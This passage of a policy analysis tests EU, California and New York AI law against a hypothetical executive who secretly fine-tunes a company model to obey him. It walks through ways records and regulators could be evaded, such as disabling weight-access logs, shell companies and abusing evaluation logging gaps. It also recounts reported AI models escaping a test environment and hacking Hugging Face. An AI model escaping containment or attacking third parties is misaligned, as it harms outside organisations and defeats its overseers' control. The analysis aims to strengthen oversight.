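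The company could still have violated its framework or the ban on false statements. If it promised in the framework to log every access to the weights and the team switched the log off, it violated the framework. If it later announces that it followed the framework, it has probably also made a false statement, and the two violations could cost it up to $2 million. With a vaguer framework, the company might have hidden the run without violating the framework or making a false statement.

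### New York's two versions

New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The legislature had passed it as S6953-B. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the identical Assembly bill. In March 2026 the governor signed a second law, S8828. Its text, on the New York State Senate's website, repeals the first act's operative article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53.

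| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must keep | Information redacted from published documents | The unredacted safety protocol and its revision history; details of tests and their results | Information redacted from published documents |
| For how long | Five years | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Express penalty for failing to keep it | No | Yes | No |
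| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Internal use counts as deployment | No | Yes, except for development, evaluation and legal compliance | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The December version had two retention duties. The first covered the safety and security protocol, a document much like California's framework. A developer had to keep an unredacted copy, including "records and dates of any updates or revisions", and send a redacted copy to the state. It also had to give officials access to the protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. If someone at the company later rewrote an old version, the Attorney General could have compared it with the state's copy, except where that copy was redacted.

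The other duty was to record the tests used to assess a model, and their results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. This came closer than anything in SB 53 to requiring a record made at the time of testing, and it would have given outsiders some way to check the company's account. However, the December version did not require the company to keep the checkpoint it had tested. If the checkpoint was gone, an outsider could repeat the procedure on a later model and get a different score even if the company had reported its results honestly.

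Neither duty covered training logs. The December version would still have restricted the executive more, because "deploy" included the company's own use of a model. Before using the private copy for anything beyond development or evaluation, the company would have needed a protocol, test records and appropriate safeguards. The executive might have called the whole project an evaluation, but that claim would have become harder to defend the longer the team used the copy for other work.

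The definition of a safety incident was also wider, including unauthorised use of a frontier model and the critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". There had to be demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the act set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but no one had to have been killed or injured. Disabling the controls on the weights to make the private copy might have met that test, but it would not meet California's definition, which the March version adopted.

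Several other provisions of the December version disappeared. It had prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction. It had also required the protocol to name senior staff responsible for compliance, which would at least have identified someone to question. An earlier draft, also published by the New York State Senate, had required annual independent audits, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill.

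The change to the rule on false statements is more mixed. The December version prohibited knowing falsehoods and "omissions" in the required documents, and the executive plans to leave the run out of those documents. The March version doesn't mention omissions. But it also applies to statements outside those documents, and the Attorney General no longer has to prove that the company knew a statement was false. The company can still rely on the same good-faith exception as in California.

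The March version is also stronger in that it expressly counts fine-tuning towards the compute threshold, requires regular summaries of internal-use risk and makes the detailed framework enforceable.

New York's law also created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, and companies need its agreement to send the summaries less often than every three months. Each large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. If a developer fails to file the statement or correct false information in it, the office can hold a hearing and then impose a penalty of $1,000 a day.

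The New York office's rulemaking power may matter more for training records. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. In California, SB 53 expressly authorizes the Office of Emergency Services to make rules only on which federal incident-reporting standards count as equivalent. New York's office could plausibly require companies' frameworks to explain how they log access to model weights, since the act already requires a detailed description of how companies secure those weights. A rule requiring companies to keep training logs for a stated period would be easier to challenge, because the provision on additional requirements mentions reporting and publication but not retention.

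### Training data and the former federal rule

Since 1 January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers that offer generative AI systems to the public in California to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers details such as the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer first used each dataset. The law has no compute threshold, so it applies to many companies that SB 53 does not cover. Developers must update the documentation when they substantially modify a system, which can include fine-tuning, but only if they make the modified system publicly available. The executive's private copy would therefore not require an update. AB 2013 sets no retention period for the records behind the summary and has no penalty clause of its own.

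A proposed federal rule came closer than the state laws to making developers tell the government about training while it was happening. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover the training, the security measures protecting it, the results of safety tests and who held the weights. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

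If the system had lasted, the government could have compared a company's later documents with a series of dated reports, some written before training finished. Those reports probably still would not have covered the executive's run, because the proposed rule applied its threshold to individual training runs, and a small fine-tune would fall far below it.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The lawsuit makes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither that report nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

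Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. The attack seems to have fallen outside the law's definitions. A cyberattack that a model carries out on its own generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and this one apparently did not.

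The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose penalty section provides only a capped fine. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a future Attorney General might use it against a company that broke SB 53's retention rule, even though SB 53 sets no penalty for that.

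The complaint alleges that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Bonta's office also says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI disputes this, saying that it has published technical and independent reports, that it has engaged constructively with the office, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Whoever is right, the state has had to seek an account of the events from OpenAI because SB 53 did not require the company to file one.

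OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would bring the law closer to a logging duty, since monitoring normally produces logs. But OpenAI has in mind incidents in which a model could break through a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. A developer could comply fully by monitoring what its models do, without recording which staff members changed them.

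### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state regulation of AI and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a federal rule made under one, so an executive order cannot do it alone. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. One proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits.

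California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but SB 53 does not require developers to send one to California.

A broad federal law could replace state incident reports and also pre-empt the duty to comply with a published framework. A company that broke a promise to log access to its weights would then face no penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The state's Attorney General might still argue that a false promise misled consumers, if Congress left the state's general consumer protection law in place.

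## Training runs that fall outside the duties

The hidden fine-tune can violate a documentation duty only if the duty covers it. An executive could argue that it doesn't because the model never left the company, the run was tiny, the work was for a government, or the team started from a model whose weights are public. The AI Act and SB 53 treat these situations quite differently, and it is unsettled how the AI Act applies to several of them.

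### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release from the Act, and Article 2(6) exempts models built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

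The executive's copy fits these exclusions badly. The team wants it to carry out orders, which is not research, and the phrase "before they are placed on the market" suggests an exclusion meant for models on their way to release. Internal models that help to build their successors are harder to classify. On a literal reading, a model that writes training code is "used for" development, so the exclusion would apply. On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers only work on the model itself, so it would not apply to a model that the company's engineers rely on every day.

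Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as being on the market if the company's internal use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that this is so "at least" in those two situations, so others may also count.

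A model that screens a developer's job applicants in Dublin would therefore count as placed on the market. The executive's copy might count too, if the orders affected the rights of people in Europe, but the AI Office would first have to find out what the orders were.

The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. If that includes internal models, the executive has no exclusion to rely on. The company would reply that EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. It might add that no obligations are "relevant" to a model that nobody has placed on the market.

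Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment and sets out several ways it might. One relies on the Act's rules on AI systems. A model becomes part of a system once the company adds something like a user interface, and a company can put a system into service for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. This argument might fail if all the system's users work in California, although the Act can also apply to a system outside the EU if its output is used there.

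Companies commonly use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and that Anthropic made substantial internal use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before deploying it. If the exclusions cover such periods, a company could use a powerful model for months without any duty to document it, or indefinitely if it never released the model.

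Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. The paper was prompted by the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The word "research" would not by itself exempt the model, since the Act's scope depends on what a model is used for, and breaking into another company's systems plainly affected a third party.

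SB 53 has no equivalent research exclusion. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model, and the definition of catastrophic risk, in the text that AGORA reproduces, includes risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and in the summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. Research matters mainly to the definition of "deploy", which excludes giving a model to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it. The executive could therefore give the private copy to an outside contractor for further development without having to publish a transparency report.

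### Small changes to a model already on sale

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the same provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft, confirms that the original provider's fine-tuning never creates a new model, regardless of its size.

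The European Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly make small changes to their models, and it could not yet find a good way to separate the changes that matter from the rest. Treating every descendant of one pre-training run as the same model at least gives companies some certainty.

On the Commission's view, the private copy is the same model as the original, which is already on the market. That view removes the executive's best argument for the research exclusion, and it means the duty to keep the documentation up to date also covers the copy. The Code's version of the duty expressly covers "updated versions of the same model" (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025).

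The AI Act covers a small private fine-tune of a released model more clearly than a new model that a company trains from scratch and keeps to itself. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends. But the Commission describes the companies it expects to notify as those training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A company with no such plan could deny that it was the model's provider. It would still have trouble hiding the run from its staff, since pre-training a frontier model occupies a large cluster for weeks.

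The Commission's guidelines on what counts as one model do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue that nobody has placed the private copy on the market, because it behaves differently from the product and no customer can reach it. General EU product law offers some support for this argument, since under it a manufacturer places each individual product on the market, rather than a type of product. The Commission could answer that this rule does not suit software copies well, and that the company's argument would let any provider escape the duty to update its documentation by keeping the altered version private.

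#### When someone else makes the change

The guidelines set a different test for "downstream modifiers", meaning companies that alter someone else's model. They become the provider of the altered model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

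Suppose the original model has a trillion parameters and took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is 8 × 10^24. The modifier would have to train on about 1.3 trillion tokens to reach it, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The fine-tune on ten million tokens considered earlier would use 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

A modifier that does not know how much compute the original model took, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of the Act's threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A modifier that used 5 × 10^24 operations on the trillion-parameter model would therefore be a provider if it could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, but would fall below the threshold if it knew the figure.

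The Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a single fixed figure would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. However, compute is a poor guide to some of the changes that matter most. Training away a model's refusals, for example, can take very little compute and still make the model much more dangerous. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that such a change significantly alters systemic risk, but a small company that relied on the figure would have good grounds to object.

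An executive might try to exploit the difference between the two rules by sending the weights to a separate company to fine-tune. If that company acts on the developer's behalf, the work still belongs to the original model's lifecycle. The Commission decides case by case who made a modification, and considers control over the weights an important factor. A shell company that the executive secretly controlled would probably not count as separate from the developer if the connection were known.

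#### Fine-tuning under SB 53

California has no minimum size for a fine-tune either, because SB 53 adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training run. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9.7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. That is above the 10^26 threshold, so the fine-tuning makes it a frontier model.

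The shell company might more easily avoid the duties in California. The statute combines affiliates' revenue when it defines a large frontier developer, but it does not expressly combine their compute, so the shell could argue that it had not itself used 10^26 operations to train anything. The parent company would still have to follow its own framework, including any promises about transferring unreleased weights.

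Both laws are less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. If a trillion-parameter teacher generated those tokens, that took another 10^25 operations, at roughly two per parameter per token. The European Commission counts the compute for generating private synthetic data, but not the compute for training the teacher, so the student's total would be 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but far below California's. SB 53 also counts compute used for modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but it is doubtful that a student trained from scratch is a modification of its teacher.

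### Work for a government

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, whatever kind of organisation does the work, so it can cover a private contractor. It does not require a contract or a named agency.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit. If a company also sells the same system to the public, or later uses a military system for ordinary business, the exclusion does not cover that other use. A special version for an intelligence agency is a harder case, because the agency's system may be excluded, but under the Commission's guidelines the model inside it is the same one the company sells commercially. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas Article 2(6) mentions both systems and models. The AI Office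 could therefore argue that the company must still document the model. The company would reply that it makes little sense to exclude a secret system and then require the company to describe how it trained the model inside. That reply seems fairly strong, especially since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

SB 53 has no general exemption for government work. One of its two narrower provisions excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore leave those risks out of its framework and assessments, but it remains a frontier developer and the model remains a frontier model. It is unclear whether a contractor's training run counts as an activity of the government.

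Under the other provision, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a contract forbade the company to tell anyone outside the federal government that a certain model exists, the company could omit the model from its summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. It would still have to log access to the model's weights if it had promised this in its framework, because it could keep the log without disclosing it. If the contract also required the company to destroy the logs when the work ended, SB 53 would not require the company to keep them, despite that promise.

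California does not control what these contracts contain. An agency and a developer could deliberately include a clause that conflicts with the state's record-keeping duties, and a state official who asked about the missing records might not be allowed to see the clause that excused their absence.

Neither provision would help an executive acting alone, who has no federal contract and is not carrying out federal activity. They matter more if officials are involved, because a group inside a government could commission a model loyal to itself under a classified contract. The group's activity might not be "lawful", but the Attorney General of California would have to prove it was unlawful with very little access to the facts.

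### Open-weight models

Article 53(2), as reproduced by the European Commission, exempts providers of free and open-source models from drawing up the technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

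The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. A developer that offers the model only through its own paid service also loses the exemption. A licence can still contain proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

The exemption is therefore useful mainly for open models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The lower figure is the level at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose. The larger Olmo 3 model, at roughly 10^24, is within this range. The Allen Institute published its training logs anyway, but if another developer had released a similar model on the same terms, the AI Act would probably not have required even a written description of the training.

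The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation and that their openness already provides a good deal of transparency. It says providers must still summarise their training data because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained it on. Publication does not necessarily reveal how the developer trained the model either. Someone who downloads the weights can test how the model behaves but can't see which runs produced it or who ordered them.

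This exemption does not cover the executive's run, because the original model is above 10^25 FLOP. However, if another company has published the weights of a capable enough model, the team could download and fine-tune that instead. As a downstream modifier far below the one-third threshold, the developer would probably owe no documentation under the AI Act. The job scheduler would still record the run, but the log of access to the company's own weights would not.

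SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Publishing the weights of a frontier model counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish the usual transparency report. The statute is less clear about a large developer that privately fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The developer's framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the developer could argue that a downloaded model isn't one of its own. The Attorney General could counter that the rule on compute refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" without requiring the developer to have trained it.

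### Reasons for the exemptions, and an objection

Researchers run many experiments that lead nowhere. Writing up each one for a regulator would take time away from research, and most of the reports would be of little use. Governments also worry that a description of how a contractor trained a military model might show an adversary what the model can do. Compliance would cost small firms more relative to their size. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third test as a way to support innovation, because most companies that fine-tune a model will have no provider duties. California's legislature likewise wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

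These are good reasons, but a training run meant to concentrate power would often have the same features that exempt other runs. It would probably be secret and internal, might need very little compute, and might have a government as its customer. The drafters had laboratories, defence ministries and start-ups in mind, but an executive or official with bad intentions can describe a run in the same terms.

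These reasons also justify secrecy and less paperwork better than they justify keeping no log. A defence ministry could keep a contractor's training log under its own classification rules. A research team could use software to record each job automatically, as Ojewale and colleagues' library does for fine-tuning. Logs take up storage and could leak, but the entries for a short fine-tune are small. A law could excuse a developer from describing or disclosing a run and still require a basic log.

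Outsiders also often can't check whether an exemption applies without the training records themselves. The European Commission notes that deciding whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of its training. California has recognised a similar problem with its compute threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered. For now, when a company claims that a model came from a separate research run or stayed below the 10^26 threshold, usually only that company has the evidence.

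### Verdict on the executive's run

The AI Act probably covers the run as described, a small private fine-tune of the company's own released model, but this is arguable until the Court of Justice rules on it. If the Act does apply, the small size of the run is no excuse. SB 53 clearly covers the resulting model, although that alone does not oblige the company to record the run. Changing the facts slightly makes both answers less certain:

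| The hidden run | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of the company's own released model | Arguable: probably covered, on the Commission's non-binding reading | Settled: covered, with no transparency report for purely internal use |
| New model that the company trains from scratch and never releases | Arguable: depends on Recital 97 and on how the company uses the model | Settled: covered above 10^26 operations |
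| Fine-tune for a government's secret security work | Arguable: probably excluded if the use is exclusively for national security | Arguable: depends on the terms of any federal contract |
| Fine-tune of another company's open-weight model | Arguable: probably not covered, because the run is below the one-third threshold | Arguable: depends on whether the model counts as the developer's own |

The answers in the first two rows should be the same under New York's final text as under SB 53, because both treat fine-tuning and internal use in much the same way.

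## Regulators' powers to demand records and inspect models

A regulator can learn about a training run by asking the company for documents and answers, testing the model, or entering the company's premises and copying records. The first two methods usually give the company time to prepare, because its own staff gather the documents and set up access to the model. Only a surprise visit lets officials see the records before anyone can alter them. For general-purpose models, the AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to request documents and answers and to test models, but does not expressly allow it to enter premises and copy records.

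### Requests for documents and answers

Under Article 91, the European Commission may request the documentation that providers draw up under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The text on the Commission's *Article 91* page does not require it to suspect a breach first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. National authorities cannot send these requests themselves, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

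"Additional information" could include a training log, which the Commission could use to check the compute figure in the documentation. A company might object that checking a rounded number doesn't require a list of every job. The Commission could answer that it cannot check a total without seeing the entries that make it up.

The Commission can also request information that no existing document contains, such as which fine-tunes of a model the company has done since January. The company would then have to compile a list. This partly makes up for the lack of a duty to keep a log, but the company would write the list after the event, knowing that the Commission would read it.

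A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for a reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. Before the deadline passes, a provider can ask for more time, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

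The people who legally represent the company must answer the Commission's question, although lawyers may answer for them. In the example, that probably means the chief executive, who has the most reason to hide the run, or someone who works for the chief executive.

Article 101 sets the fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

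- it infringed the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- it did not comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- it did not carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- it did not give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

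A company might also stall. Article 101's rules for setting the amount of a penalty mention periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company refuses to cooperate. But the only sanction the article expressly empowers the Commission to impose on a model provider is a fine. The Commission could presumably send a second request and fine the company again if it ignored that too, but this would take longer than a daily penalty.

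Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot assess compliance without reliable information about how developers trained their models. Article 91 lets the Commission compel developers to answer its requests but gives it no way to verify their answers.

### Evaluations and corrective measures

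Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground applies only to the most capable models, but the AI Office can use it without first requesting documents.

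The Act itself mentions access through an API, which is a standard connection for sending a model requests, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation spells out what this may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it
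- every level of access that the provider's employees have

The list is not exhaustive. The Commission must set out in a formal decision which tools and components it wants, on what conditions and by when. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond. The provider must ensure no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, so it could not slow the Commission's account so much that thorough testing became impractical.

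These powers are strong for finding out what a model can do, but less suited to finding out how the company trained it. The regulation names the infrastructure used for hosting a model, which may be separate from the cluster where the company trains models and keeps the scheduler's log. The Commission could point out that it may ask for any access employees have, and that some employees can read that log. The company could reply that Article 92 provides for access to a model, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act to the rest of the company's network. A court might accept either argument.

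The access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission tested only the released model, it would find that the model refuses the executive's orders, as it should. The Commission would therefore have to request every version, including internal ones. This would be reasonable, since the Commission itself considers all these versions to be one model. An evaluator with both the released and internal weights could quickly establish that they differ, but could not determine from the weights who ordered the change.

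According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider take measures to comply with the documentation duties, and may also request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request steps to reduce that risk. A provider that ignores any of these requests risks a fine. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

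In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It must have made a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, which would have little effect on a private copy. The wording might support an order to preserve records, but the Commission would already need evidence of a breach to issue such an order.

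### Logs of the Commission's own access

Article 2(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that "could track or record the Commission's access" to the model. There are good reasons for this rule, though it may seem odd in a law that depends so heavily on records.

A company that could read the Commission's test questions could train its model to answer them well, or give the Commission's account a better-behaved version of the model. It could also work out what the Commission suspected. For example, if evaluators repeatedly asked whether a model would obey a particular executive, that executive would know to delete the private copy. Some tests may also contain dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons, which should not be stored in a company's ordinary logs.

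The rule covers only logging that could record the Commission's access, and only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The draft, which the Commission opened for comment in March 2026 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026), went further. It would have allowed the Commission to have logging measures disabled and removed, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

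Even so, the rule can leave the company with no log of what evaluators did, although they may be able to read the weights and change the state of the system. If the weights leaked that week, or a setting changed, the company could not easily show whether one of its own staff was responsible. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission to keep its own log.

A dishonest company could also use the gap in logging to hide its own activity. Suppose the Commission asks for logging to stop on one account for three days. The executive's team switches it off across the whole cluster, runs an unlogged fine-tune and later blames the missing entries on the evaluation. The Commission could disprove this by producing its decision, but only if the decision named the account and the dates. The Commission could add a further safeguard by writing its own log, sealing it and giving the company a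 digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint would let the company check later that nobody had altered the log, without revealing the test questions in the meantime.

The rule might also conflict with a developer's commitments under California's SB 53. If the developer's framework under that law commits it to logging every access to its unreleased weights, turning off the log for the Commission would break that commitment. A careful developer would write an exception for regulators into its framework, though the Attorney General would have reason to want the exception to be narrow.

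### Surprise visits

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation mentions entering premises. Based on that text, the Commission cannot make an unannounced visit to a company in its role as a model provider. But a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is also the provider of an AI system, and different rules apply to systems.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article applies to the systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1), including most systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine books and data on any medium, take copies, question staff and record their answers. They may also seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. If the company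 resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

The AI Office's on-site inspections can be unannounced. Article 75a refers to the EU's general market-surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, which lists "unannounced on-site inspections" among the powers of national authorities. The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection, but it doesn't have to inform the company until it conducts one. It can also use these powers before it opens an investigation.

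Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law. The Commission has long carried out "dawn raids" under Regulation 1/2003 on companies it suspects of running a cartel. The Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, gives the Commission similar powers and also lets it order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. The table compares the four sets of rules.

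| Power | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under Article 75(1) | Digital Services Act: largest platforms | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes, though the company must answer only a formal decision | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, with the same limit |
| Enter business premises | No express power | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Enter directors' homes | No | No express power | No express power | Yes, with a judge's permission |
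| Order a company to keep data | No express power | Yes | Yes | No express power, though inspectors can seal records |
| Daily penalties for refusing | No express power | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover | Yes, up to 5% | Yes, up to 5% |

The power to order a company to keep data may matter as much as the power to enter its premises. In January 2025, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to order X, the social network, to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms. Article 75a allows the AI Office to give a similar order for AI systems. By contrast, Article 91 does not expressly require a model provider that receives a Commission request to stop deleting its logs while it prepares an answer.

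An inspection of a chatbot could turn up evidence about the underlying model. Information collected under Article 75a may be used only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but that phrase covers the whole AI Act, including the duties on model providers. The AI Office could not, however, invent a concern about the chatbot in order to search for training logs. In 2015, the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions against Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, because the Commission had told its inspectors, before an earlier inspection, about a suspicion outside that inspection's scope. Inspectors who find evidence by chance can use it to open a new inquiry.

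The AI Office also currently has few grounds for inspecting a chatbot. The transparency rules and the bans on certain harmful practices apply now, but the rules for high-risk systems do not begin until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Officials may also enter only premises in the EU. If a developer has a sales office in Dublin but trains its models in Texas, inspectors could enter the office but not the site of the training cluster. They could still try to reach overseas records through the office's computers. In a 2024 case under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, the General Court declined to suspend an order requiring European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to provide access to staff mailboxes held in China. The ruling was interim and concerned different legislation, and it covered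 mailboxes rather than records such as scheduler logs, but it suggests that storing records abroad does not automatically put them beyond inspectors' reach.

### Time limits for fines

The Commission has five years to fine a model provider, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. A request for documents or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts this period. Even with restarts, the Commission normally loses the power to fine after ten years, not counting time spent on a challenge in the EU courts.

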